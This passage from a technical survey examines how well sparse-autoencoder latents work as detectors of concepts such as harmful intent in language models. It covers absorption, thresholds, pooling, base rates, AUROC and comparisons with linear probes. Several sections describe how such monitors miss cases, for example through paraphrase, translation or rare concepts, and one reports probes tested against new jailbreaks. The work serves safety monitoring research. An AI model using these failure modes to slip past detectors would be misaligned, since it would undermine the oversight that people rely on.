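Absorption leaves a latent that seems to cover a whole concept but misses some cases. An SAE may also split a concept into several latents that are each easy to understand, as with the three base64 latents. In one Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". A detector built on only one will miss most of the words the other covers.

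This kind of gap is fairly easy to repair. Chanin and colleagues trained classifiers on the best single latent for a letter, then the best two, and so on. For "L", the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each later one added less than 0.01. They treat a rise of more than 0.03 as a sign that the concept has split. Someone building a detector can likewise add latents until the score stops rising.

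The procedure works less well against absorption. The latent that absorbed "starts with S" covers variants of a single word, so adding it fixes only a tiny fraction of the misses. A complete S detector might need hundreds of such latents, each of which adds too little to distinguish from noise in a small test set.

Some concepts are split across several features for a deeper reason. They don't fit the usual hypothesis that each concept has a single direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, colour, years and days of the week. In the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, these lay along curves and curved surfaces, with similar values next to each other. When the team moved the activations gradually from the centre for Wednesday to the centre for Thursday, the model's answers also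 changed smoothly, so the model seems to use the curve.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on the model and found that each latent covered part of a curve and overlapped with its neighbours. None of the SAEs covered a whole curve with a small group of latents that all fired on every value, though this is possible in principle. On the curve for years, most SAEs had some latents that tracked the final digit, firing every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

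Latents like these can cause both kinds of error. Suppose a latent tracks years ending in 7, and its strongest examples come from texts about 1987. Someone who labels it "the late 1980s" will get false alarms on 1967 and 2007 and misses on 1986 and 1988. The latent reliably represents one coordinate of a year, and the errors come from treating that coordinate as the concept.

Abstract concepts can take this form too. When Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents automatically, one group concerned political bias and another the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Latents for different parts of a curve need not have similar decoder directions, and comparing those directions failed to recover the known groups. Statistics on which latents fire together, or avoid firing together, worked much better. A search for similar latents that compares only decoder directions can therefore miss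 part of a concept.

### Concepts without a latent

A rare concept may have no latent, however important it is to the detector's user. The training loss is an average over tokens, so if a concept appears on one token in ten million, a dedicated latent that reduced the squared error by 1 on each of those tokens would lower the loss by only one ten-millionth. The same latent could lower the loss far more by helping to represent a common concept more precisely.

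Adding latents helps less than one might expect. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They called a latent dead if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the latents were dead in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest therefore had 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many that fired. (Some of the "dead" latents may represent concepts too rare to appear in the sample, which would make them useful but very hard to label or test.)

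The latents can also leave out some of the information in the activations. The reconstructions in that study accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the latents missed up to 35%. If the model represents a concept in that remainder, no combination of latents will detect it, but a probe that reads the raw activations still might.

### Weak activations and false alarms

False alarms are most common where a latent barely fires. An exact test showed this for the Arabic-script latent, and Templeton and colleagues found the same pattern for broader concepts. They took four features with simple labels: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. For each, they asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well the label fitted the text at roughly 1,000 activations of different strengths.

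The label fitted nearly all the strongest activations, but the fit worsened as the activations weakened. The bridge latent activated weakly on other landmarks in San Francisco and on similar bridges elsewhere. The transit latent activated weakly on text that included instructions about which through-holes to use for mechanical parts. Since the team chose features that were easy to label, a more typical feature could well do worse.

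Templeton and colleagues consider several explanations. The model may encode its confidence in the strength of a representation, or the latent may respond more strongly to central examples of a concept than to related ones. In either case a threshold is a sensible remedy. But the label may also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only in the weaker examples, and then a threshold hides the mistake without correcting it. Overlapping directions may also interfere, so that a strong but unrelated concept makes the latent fire weakly.

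They were not very worried about these errors, because the strongest activations have the most influence on what the model does. They had also observed that setting weak activations to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse.

Some weak activations are true cases, though. In the toy example of partial absorption, the mammal latent's value was 0.22 or 0.12 on a pig, compared with 1.00 on another mammal. A threshold that removes the weak false alarms would also remove the pigs.

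### Competition between latents

Competition for places in a TopK SAE also causes misses. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens when a text is paraphrased. They asked GPT-4o to paraphrase short web texts, checked by hand that each paraphrase preserved the meaning, and ran both versions through GPT-2 and an SAE. They measured sensitivity as the share of latents active on the original that stayed active on the paraphrase.

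They trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of k, and repeated each combination three times. Rare latents, meaning those that fire on between 0.5% and 5% of activations, became less reliable as k rose:

| Places available (k) | Sensitivity of rare latents | Inputs with a very narrow gap at the cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

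Over the same range, reconstruction improved, with squared error at the largest width falling from 1.35 to 0.89. Someone who chose k by reconstruction error alone would therefore pick the SAE with the least reliable rare latents. Average sensitivity varied little with width, staying between 0.570 and 0.589.

The last column of the table suggests the cause. Scores lie closer together further down the ranking, so a small change in wording can reorder them. Huang and colleagues measured each active latent's margin, the distance between its score and the cutoff, and sorted the latents into eight groups by margin. On the paraphrase, 94.1% of latents in the group nearest the cutoff dropped out, compared with 0.6% in the group furthest from it. For example, one latent ranked 128th, the last active place, on a sentence about a band whose music "transcends language". It fell to 155th when the paraphrase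 changed this to "surpasses language barriers".

Replacing TopK with a fixed threshold for each latent stops the latents from competing, but they remain sensitive to wording. Huang and colleagues ran the same check on a Gemma Scope SAE, which uses such thresholds. Of the latents closest to their thresholds, 61.8% dropped out on the paraphrase, compared with 1.5% of those furthest away. Any detector with a cutoff will behave like this to some extent, since a case that barely clears the cutoff in one wording may fall short in another.

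The figures for k leave out the latents that fire least often. A concept like Arabic script, at 0.13% of tokens, would fall below even the "rare" band. About 11,900 of the main SAE's 12,288 latents were alive, and only 2,599 of those fell in the rare band. Nearly three quarters of the live latents fired too seldom to be included.

The test also differs from normal use because Huang and colleagues gave the SAE the average of the activations over all the tokens in a text, although it was trained to reconstruct activations for individual tokens. The averaging may have made latents fire more indiscriminately. In a separate check, rare latents that were active on one text were also active 45% of the time on a paraphrase of a completely different text, much more often than expected for latents that normally fire on at most 5% of inputs.

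The results also conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who found higher sensitivity in SAEs with more active latents per token. The two studies used different kinds of SAE, different texts and different groups of latents. The rare band may also contain different kinds of latent at different values of k, since allowing four times as many latents to fire changes how often each one fires. The link between a thin margin and a dropout is well supported because it holds latent by latent, but it is still unclear whether a low k makes a better detector.

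### Repairs and their costs

Matryoshka SAEs are the best-tested remedy for absorption. Their latents form nested groups, for instance the first 2,000, the first 8,000 and all 32,000, and training requires each group to reconstruct the activations on its own. The smallest group may have room for a mammal latent but not for a pig latent. The mammal latent then has to fire on pigs, because no other latent in its group can supply the mammal direction. Absorption can still occur between latents in the same group.

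Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven types and ran them through the *SAEBench* tests. Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores at 65,000 latents, and the paper reports a 30–40% advantage over other types on tests that include absorption. As width grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption became worse in every other type but only slightly worse in Matryoshka SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations somewhat less accurately than TopK SAEs with the same number of active latents. Their advantage often disappeared when more than 200 latents were active per token, though absorption is less of a problem at that level anyway.

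These results concern first letters, so the gain in recall for a safety concept is still unknown. Nested groups also don't solve the problem of curved concepts. Bhalla and colleagues included Matryoshka SAEs among their five types and still found years and days scattered over many latents.

To reduce dropouts at the cutoff, Huang and colleagues propose an additional training term called pairwise rank stabilization. During training, the SAE also receives pairs of texts with the same meaning. If a latent is active on the first text, the loss rises unless its score on the second stays slightly above the scores of the latents just below the cutoff. The term affects only the order of the latents around the cutoff.

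The method raised the sensitivity of rare latents in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555 on 1,712 pairs that were not used to design it. Squared error rose only from 0.880 to 0.888, and the share of live latents barely changed. A cruder approach tried to widen the gap at the cutoff for every input. It halved the number of inputs with very narrow gaps, but squared error quadrupled, more than a quarter of the latents went dead, and sensitivity fell.

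Even with the better method, rare latents failed to fire on 45% of the paraphrases. The gain also depended on the model. In smaller tests, sensitivity rose by 1.7 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where it was already 0.93, and fell by 0.8 points on Gemma 2 9B.

A more serious problem is that the method increased false alarms. In the separate check with mismatched texts, it raised the share of latents that stayed active on a true paraphrase from 0.690 to 0.755, but it also raised the share active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text from 0.452 to 0.507. So most of the improvement came from latents firing more often in general. A detector depends on the difference between the two shares, which grew only from 0.238 to 0.248.

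### Misses that repeat and misses that depend on wording

Two mammal detectors can have the same recall of 80% and still fail very differently. Suppose the first never fires on pigs, which make up a fifth of the mammals in the test, and the second misses a random fifth of the texts about every animal. Given ten texts about pigs, the first will catch none. The second will almost certainly catch at least one, if its misses are independent. (They won't be entirely independent in practice, because a latent that is close to its cutoff on one wording will often be close on the next.)

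Misses are systematic when absorption is complete, when the detector uses only one piece of a split concept, or when the concept has no latent. Misses that occur because a latent falls just below a cutoff depend on the text's wording. Partial absorption falls between the two, since the weakened latent may clear the threshold only when a text expresses the concept strongly.

Lowering the threshold helps with only some of these misses. If a latent just missed the cutoff, a lower threshold will recover the case, along with some false alarms. Under complete absorption in the toy model, the mammal latent's encoder gives 1 − 1 = 0 on a text about a pig, the same as on a text without any mammal, so no threshold can separate the two. Detecting the pig then requires another latent or a different method.

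Rewording a missed text can help tell the kinds of miss apart, but the result can be misread. An absorbing latent may respond to a particular word, as the latent for "short" does. If a latent for one drug's common name has absorbed the general concept of a request for illegal drugs, a paraphrase that uses slang may make the general latent fire. The miss would then look like an accident of wording, but it would recur whenever someone used the common name.

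It is therefore better to reword the text in several ways and record the latent's score before the threshold is applied, not just whether it fired. Scores scattered around the threshold suggest that the miss depends on wording. A score that falls to the level of unrelated text whenever a certain word or subtopic appears suggests a systematic miss. The next step is to look for other latents that fire on those versions but not on unrelated text, since any of them could detect what the first one misses. If there are none, a linear probe trained on the raw activations can show whether the model represents the concept there at all.

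## How precision trades against recall

A detector can often miss fewer cases by raising more false alarms, or the reverse. The number of latents an SAE is trained to activate at once affects this balance. Users can then shift it by changing a latent's threshold, combining several latents, or changing how token-level values are combined to classify a whole text.

### How many latents fire

To measure both kinds of error exactly, researchers need to know when a concept is present, and in a real language model they rarely do. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) therefore built artificial activations from known concepts. They generated 16,384 directions in a 768-dimensional space, each representing one concept (they call these features). An average sample contains about 34 concepts, each at its own strength. Its activation is the sum of their directions, scaled by those strengths,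 plus a fixed offset. About two thirds of the concepts belong to trees in which a child can be present only if its parent is, as "pig" can be present only if "mammal" is.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on this data. They chose fewer latents than concepts because they expect SAEs for real models to have fewer latents than concepts too. They matched each latent to the concept with the closest direction, counted the latent as firing whenever its value was above zero, and calculated its precision P, recall R and F1, which is 2PR / (P + R). The published scores are averages over all latents.

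As L0 rose, recall went up and precision went down. About 25 of the 4,096 most common concepts are present in an average sample. An SAE that activates 15 latents has to miss some of these concepts, while one that activates 45 will probably include latents whose concepts are absent.

The same trade-off appears in real models. In the first-letter experiments on Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found that letter latents had high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with a high L0. The best L0 differed from letter to letter, so no single setting suits every concept. In a related result from 2024, Gao and colleagues found that with more active latents, explanations based on simple token patterns fitted the latents less well, but probes trained on the latents did better.

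The type of SAE also matters. The benchmark's documentation, Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench*, gives these results:

| SAE type | F1 at L0 = 20 | F1 at L0 = 25 | Variance explained at L0 = 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matryoshka | 0.86 | 0.88 | 78% |
| JumpReLU | 0.82 | 0.73 | 80% |
| BatchTopK | 0.82 | 0.73 | 79% |
| Standard (penalty on the sum) | 0.58 | 0.56 | 77% |
| Matching pursuit | 0.44 | 0.45 | 84% |

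BatchTopK is a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents per sample instead of the exact number for each one. Matching pursuit picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next. Matching pursuit reconstructs the activations best, but its latents are the worst detectors, so reconstruction quality is a poor guide to detection quality here.

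BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs do worse with 25 active latents than with 20, even though about 25 of the common concepts are present. Decode Research attributes this to absorption, which lets one latent stand in for two concepts. The model then probably activates another latent whose concept is absent. Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, do slightly better at 25 than at 20.

Setting L0 too low can produce latents that mix several concepts. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) showed this in a smaller artificial model by comparing trained SAEs with one that had exactly the right directions. When L0 was below the true number of active concepts, the trained SAEs' mixed latents reconstructed the activations better than the correct ones did. A very low L0 therefore doesn't guarantee precise latents, and comparing SAEs by reconstruction at a fixed L0 may favor the wrong one.

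Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes on the same activations, and the probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, compared with 0.88 for the best SAE. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the researchers tried 499 thresholds for each probe and kept the one with the highest F1, but left every latent's threshold at zero.

A better threshold might recover some of the difference. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs of five types on the same data, with L0 ranging from 15 to 45. For most types, F1 fell once L0 passed its best value, but the latents' directions stayed about as close to the true directions. The extra firing didn't lower scores on tests that train a classifier on a few latents, because the classifier can learn its own threshold for a latent that fires too often.

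### How far the artificial data can be trusted

The artificial data is easier than a real model in one respect, because every concept is a single direction by construction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that SAEs still fall short, so curved or otherwise complicated concepts can't be the only cause of the failures. They chose the overlap between directions to resemble that of a billion concepts in a model about the size of Gemma 2 2B. Nobody knows how many concepts such a model represents, or how they are nested and correlated, and real activations may have properties that the benchmark leaves out.

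The ranking of SAE types is less certain than the effect of L0. Korznikov and colleagues ran four types on the same benchmark with their own training settings and measured how closely the latents matched the true directions. TopK came first with a similarity of 0.64 at k = 20, and Matryoshka came last with 0.31. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also compared directions, but by their measure Matryoshka came first at an L0 of 25. Both teams used the same artificial model, so the disagreement probably comes from differences in how they trained and configured the SAEs.

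High scores on the benchmark may not carry over to language models either. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, a post by one of the benchmark's authors, reports that an AI coding agent raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 in about two days. The post's author suspects that the agent partly tuned its design to this one artificial model, and tests on real language models had not shown a clear gain. The result does show that an SAE can score above 0.88 on this data.

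### Moving the threshold

Anyone who uses a latent as a detector can require more than a value above zero. They can also go below zero by reading the encoder's output before ReLU removes the negative values. Suppose the latent from the earlier example, tested on 10,000 texts of which 100 contain the concept, gives these results:

| Threshold | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
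| −1 | 80 | 120 | 40% | 80% |
| 0 | 70 | 10 | 87.5% | 70% |
| 1 | 62 | 4 | 94% | 62% |
| 3 | 45 | 1 | 98% | 45% |

Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 adds 14 alarms, of which 8 are correct. Lowering it from 0 to −1 adds another 120, of which only 10, or one in twelve, are correct. Overall precision at −1 is still 40%, so comparing neighbouring rows better shows what a reviewer gains by reading the additional alarms.

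Raising the threshold can never increase recall, and it usually increases precision, as it did for the Arabic-script latent. But it can reduce precision if the latent responds most strongly to something other than the concept. For example, a latent labelled "requests for illegal drugs" might respond most strongly to pharmacy reference texts, and a higher threshold would then remove the correct alarms first.

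The trade-off is worse when a concept's strength varies a lot. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased this variation in their artificial data, and F1 fell for every type of SAE. A weak occurrence of one concept looks much like interference from the others, so no threshold separates the two cleanly.

A threshold should come from different examples than those used to report the detector's performance. Someone who tries hundreds of thresholds on the test set and reports the best result will overstate performance, for the same reason that the best of many thousands of latents looks better than it is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the probes' thresholds on samples separate from the test data.

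### Combining latents

If one latent misses too much, several together may do better. The simplest rule raises an alarm when any of them fires. How much this helps depends on how far the latents catch the same cases. Take three latents that each have a recall of 40%:

| How the latents overlap | Any one fires | At least two fire | All three fire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They catch the same cases | 40% | 40% | 40% |
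| They catch cases independently | 78% | 35% | 6% |
| They overlap as little as possible | 100% | 20% | 0% |

If the three latents miss independently, all three miss a given text with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, so their combined recall is about 78%. Their individual shares add up to 120%, so with the least possible overlap they would cover every case, and a fifth of the cases twice.

Real latents can fall anywhere in this range. Latents that all respond to the same obvious wording will be close to the first row, while latents that split a concept between them, such as the base64 latents for letters and digits, will be closer to the last row.

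The any-fires rule also adds false alarms. Suppose each of the three latents fires on 0.1% of harmless texts, and no two fire on the same harmless text. Among 10,000 texts with 100 true cases, one latent gives 40 correct alarms and about 10 false ones, so its precision is 80%. All three together give about 30 false alarms. Their precision is 57% if they catch the same true cases, 72% if they catch them independently and 77% if the cases they catch overlap as little as possible.

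Before adding a latent, it is therefore best to test it only on the texts where the existing ones do not activate. A latent with excellent overall precision and recall may catch nothing new there, while one with a recall of 5% may be worth including if all the others miss the cases it catches.

Requiring agreement has the opposite effect. If the three latents' false alarms were independent, all three would fire on only one harmless text in a billion. But false alarms are rarely independent, because a text that resembles the concept enough to activate one latent may well activate the others. A news report about a drug seizure, for example, could activate every latent that responds to illegal drugs. Requiring agreement also works badly when the latents cover different parts of a concept. In the last row of the table, requiring all three to fire would catch nothing.

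### From tokens to texts

An SAE produces a value for every token, so a long text gives a latent many chances to fire by mistake. If the false-positive rate per token is f and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless text of n tokens is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 1 in 100,000, this is about 0.13% for a passage of 128 tokens, 1% for 1,000 tokens and 9.5% for 10,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, the length of a novel or a long session with a coding assistant, it reaches 63%. Keeping the rate for 10,000-token texts at 0.1% would require a rate per token of about 1 in 10 million.

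These figures are usually too pessimistic, because errors tend to come in groups. A latent that fires on requests for explosives but also on chemistry homework may fire on dozens of tokens in one homework text and on none in the next hundred texts. If the false firings come in runs of ten, the 10,000-token text has one tenth as many separate chances of an error, and its false-alarm rate is about 1% instead of 9.5%. The size of these groups is hard to predict, so it is more practical to measure the false-positive rate on whole texts of the length the detector will be used on.

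A longer text also gives the detector more chances to catch a true case, unless its misses are systematic. If its misses are independent, a latent that fires on 30% of relevant tokens will fire on at least one of ten such tokens about 97% of the time.

The usual rule, which flags a text if the latent exceeds its threshold anywhere in it, is called maximum pooling. Averaging the latent's values over all the tokens is mean pooling. An intermediate option is to average over short windows and take the highest window. Each method can rank the same texts differently, as in this example of three texts with 10,000 tokens each:

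| Text | Maximum | Mean | Highest 20-token average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful request, with a value of 4 on 20 tokens in a row | 4 | 0.008 | 4 |
| Harmless, with a value of 0.5 on every fiftieth token | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.025 |
| Harmless, with a value of 6 on one token | 6 | 0.0006 | 0.3 |

Maximum pooling ranks the text with one stray spike above the harmful request. Mean pooling avoids that error but ranks the text with faint, scattered activity highest, because averaging over the 9,980 other tokens dilutes the request's activity. The windowed average ranks the harmful request first by a wide margin.

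The example favors the windowed average because the harmful passage is exactly 20 tokens long. A concept that shows up on a single token would look like the spike in the last row, and maximum pooling would be the better choice. The mean works better for something spread through the whole text, such as its language or a persistently hostile tone. Text length still affects windowed averages, because the detector takes the highest average and a longer text contains more windows.

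Differences in pooling matter, though the evidence concerns classifiers that use many latents at once. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, used Gemma Scope SAEs to classify jailbreak attempts, harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages. They compared adding up each latent's values over all the tokens with keeping only the 20 or 50 strongest latents on each token. They also tried reducing each latent's total to a yes or no, depending on whether it exceeded 1. The yes-or-no version of the full sum did about as well as the best version with selected latents and took less computation.

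A fixed cut-off on a sum would be risky for a detector built on one latent. The sum is the mean multiplied by the number of tokens, so it grows with the length of the text. In the table above, the sums are 80, 100 and 6, so all three texts exceed a cut-off of 1. The classifiers that Gallifant and colleagues trained may compensate for such errors by weighing thousands of latents against one another, which a detector with one latent cannot do.

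### Rare concepts

The latent in the running example has a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of about 0.1% (10 in 9,900). Its precision was 87.5% at a base rate of 1% and about 41% at a base rate of 0.1%. If the concept occurs in only 1 text in 10,000, as a serious attempt at misuse might, then 100 texts in a million contain it, and the latent catches 70 of them. It also fires on about 1,010 of the 999,900 harmless texts. Only 70 of its 1,080 alarms are correct, so its precision is about 6.5%.

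In general, for a base rate p, recall R and false-positive rate f,

precision = Rp / (Rp + f(1 − p))

Equivalently, an alarm multiplies the odds that the concept is present by R / f, which is about 693 for this latent. Odds of 1 to 99 become 7 to 1, and odds of 1 to 9,999 become about 1 to 14.

When a concept is this rare, a lower false-positive rate improves precision far more than higher recall does. In a million texts, perfect recall at the same false-positive rate would give 100 correct alarms out of 1,110, a precision of 9%. With a threshold of 3, the latent's recall was 45%, but it fired on only one of the 9,900 harmless texts. At those rates, a million texts would give 45 correct alarms and about 101 false ones, a precision of 31%.

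Whether 6.5% precision is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. An alarm would be a poor basis for suspending someone's account, but it could be good enough for choosing which texts to send to a slower, more accurate check, since the 1,080 alarms include most of the true cases and leave out 99.9% of the texts.

This problem doesn't show up on balanced test sets, such as the query pairs in Safe-SAIL. In the tests on artificial data, Chanin trained classifiers on 16 latents and evaluated them on balanced sets. For concepts within the SAE's range, accuracy was above 99% for almost every trained SAE. But if a concept occurs in 1 text in 10,000, a classifier that is wrong on 1% of texts without the concept will raise about 100 false alarms for each correct one.

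The F1 scores from SynthSAEBench also apply only at the benchmark's base rates. A sample contains about 25 of the 4,096 common concepts, so the average common concept occurs in about 0.6% of samples. At that base rate, a latent with precision and recall of 0.88 has a false-positive rate of about 0.07%. If the concept occurred in 1 sample in 10,000 and the latent's recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, its precision would fall from 0.88 to about 0.11.

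### The limits of AUROC

AUROC is popular partly because it doesn't depend on the base rate or the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a random true case above a random harmless one, which equals its average recall over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. Most of that range is irrelevant to a detector for a rare concept. If 1 text in 10,000 is a true case, nobody will use a threshold that flags 20% of harmless texts, yet recall at that false-positive rate counts as much towards AUROC as recall at any other.

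AUROC can therefore favour the wrong detector when false positives must be rare. The latent in the running example, used as a yes-or-no detector, catches 70% of true cases and flags 0.1% of harmless texts. Its AUROC is (1 + 0.70 − 0.001) / 2, or about 0.85, because the 30% of true cases it misses tie with nearly all the harmless texts, and each tie counts as half. A detector that ranks every true case above 99% of harmless texts and below the other 1% has an AUROC of 0.99, but at the latent's false-positive rate of 0.1% it catches no true cases. In a million texts with 100 true cases, this second detector would raise about 10,000 false alarms before catching any of them.

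AUROC can put a latent at a disadvantage against a detector that gives every text a graded score. A latent is zero on most texts, so it can't rank the cases it misses, which lowers its AUROC even if its alarms are very precise. The graded detector may have a higher AUROC because it ranks moderately suspicious texts above ordinary ones, which only helps at thresholds nobody would use.

A detector with a nearly perfect AUROC can still make a noticeable number of errors. The probes in SynthSAEBench had an average AUROC of 0.9999, but at the thresholds with the best F1 they missed about 3% of the true cases, and about 2% of their alarms were false. An AUROC of 0.9999 means that, on average, 1 in 10,000 harmless cases scores higher than a given true case. If a million texts included 100 true cases, about 100 harmless texts would score higher than a typical true case.

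A more useful figure is recall at a fixed low false-positive rate. The user first decides how many false alarms are acceptable. If reviewers can handle 100 per million texts, the allowed rate is 0.01%. The user then sets the threshold to meet that rate on harmless texts and measures what fraction of true cases score above it. Two detectors compared this way produce about the same number of false alarms, so the one with higher recall is better for that use.

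The drawback is that measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many harmless texts. In a test with 1,000 of them, a single false alarm gives a measured rate of 0.1%. At a threshold of 3, the running latent raised one false alarm among 9,900 harmless texts, which is still weak evidence of its true rate. That rate could plausibly be almost five times as high, which would reduce the estimated precision on the rare concept from 31% to about 9%.

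Ordinary traffic can supply the harmless texts without any labelling, because when only 1 text in 10,000 contains the concept, a random sample of a million texts is almost entirely harmless. Reviewers then only need to read the alarms and separate the true cases from the false ones. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, they would read about 100 false alarms and at most about 100 true cases. Measuring recall still requires other data, or a search through the texts on which the detector did not fire.

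## Features compared with supervised probes

A linear probe learns from labelled examples of its concept, so it should be more accurate than an SAE feature when good labels are available. Most studies find that it is, but some find the reverse. The studies are hard to compare, partly because some test a single SAE latent, while others test a classifier trained on a few latents or on all of them.

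### One latent, a few or all

A detector built on one latent is in effect a linear probe whose weights came from SAE training instead of labels. Probe training searches all possible weights, so with plenty of labels it should produce a probe about as good as the best latent or better, as long as the test data resembles the training data. On different data the latent can outperform the probe, because the probe may have learned patterns that hold only in its training set.

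A classifier over several latents can detect some concepts that no linear probe can, because ReLU sets each latent's negative values to zero. Suppose a concept is present when the activations lie beyond +1 or −1 along some direction, and absent in between. A linear probe can't detect both ends without also flagging the middle. If the SAE has a latent for each end, adding their values detects both. But the latents may leave out information that the raw activations contain, and a classifier that reads only a few latents loses more.

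A study from particle physics measured all three versions on the same data. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, examined a model that estimates a neutrino's direction from flashes of light in the Antarctic ice. They trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on its 256-number summary of each event. They then tried to predict several properties of the light pattern from the raw activations, from all the latents and from the best single latent. The scores are R², the share of the variation in a property that the prediction accounts for:

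| Property | Raw activations | All latents | Best single latent | Latents needed for 90% of the all-latents score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 32 |
| Closeness to a straight line | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 128 |
| Vertical spread | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 256 |
| Concentration of the charge | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 256 |

For three of the four properties, the full set of latents was as good as the raw activations, while the best single latent lost at least half of the score. Poor reconstruction can't explain that, because the SAE accounted for 99.4% of the variance in the activations. The information was there, but spread over tens or hundreds of latents. (The counts in the last column are upper limits, since the search added latents greedily and may have missed smaller sets.)

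The result was the same when the team tried to predict how far off the model's direction estimate would be. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed validation. To pass, a latent needed an AUROC of at least 0.75 and had to still work among events with similar brightness, number of light pulses and other properties that might have explained the result.

Some concepts did have a good latent. One latent separated bright events with few doubtful pulses from dim events dominated by such pulses, with an AUROC of 0.91, or 0.79 in the stricter comparison. Another, in an SAE for the model's second layer, detected event depth with an AUROC of 0.986, but the best latent for depth in the final layer scored only 0.598. A failed search in one layer is therefore weak evidence that other layers have no suitable latent.

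### Classifiers over a few latents

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, including recognising front-page headlines, happy tweets, basketball players and text written by ChatGPT. The main tests used Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope SAEs, and the team repeated the core ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

For each text, they ran the last token's activations through an SAE. They kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them, with one weight per latent. They also trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

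Kantamneni and colleagues chose a method for each task before seeing the test data, as a user would have to. This avoided reporting the luckiest of many test scores. They picked the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on the test data. They did this once with only the raw-activation methods and once with the SAE probes added, so any difference between the two scores came from having SAE probes available.

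With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, this procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. An extra option can lower the test score because it sometimes scores best on the validation data by chance.

The team expected SAE probes to do better in harder conditions, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in a small or noisy training set. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. Flipped labels also make validation scores unreliable, so in that test they compared one SAE probe with logistic regression. SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement in test scores at any setting, even though in some conditions the selection procedure picked them on up to 40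 tasks because they scored best on the validation data.

Kantamneni and colleagues also changed the test data for eight tasks by translating some texts, altering the spelling of names, and replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The SAE probes often performed worse than logistic regression on the changed data. In one task, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French. When the team translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one.

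The team also tested whether the SAE probe had instead relied on irrelevant latents, such as one for scientific equipment. They had a language model rank the probe's eight latents by relevance, then removed the less relevant ones. Keeping only the "living room" latent raised the AUROC on the translated texts by just 0.024, so most of the drop in performance came from the relevant latent. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", did not show that it was limited to some languages.

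In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind describe a similar test on a safety task. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's safety training), and then tested the probes on new jailbreaks. The ordinary linear probes performed nearly perfectly, and the SAE probes did worse. The team had expected the SAE probes to do better, for the same reason as Kantamneni and colleagues. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority. The two negative findings are not entirely independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

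Researchers disagree about how far such results count against SAEs. In a comment on the DeepMind post, the interpretability researcher Marks argued that even an SAE that split a model's activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not give probes that generalise better. In his view, the experiments test whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on a few sensible concepts, which may not be true however good the SAE is. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a small gap in performance would not have worried him, but a large one suggests that the SAE failed to find the right concept, or that the model does not represent "harmful intent" as a single concept.

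This dispute matters little for choosing a detector, because the SAE probe would be the worse choice for that task under either explanation. It matters more for understanding what the model represents. Another commenter pointed out that a latent may accurately capture the model's own concept of harmful intent, which could differ slightly from the benchmark's. The latent would then score lower because it matches the model's concept rather than the benchmark's.

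### Classifiers over all latents

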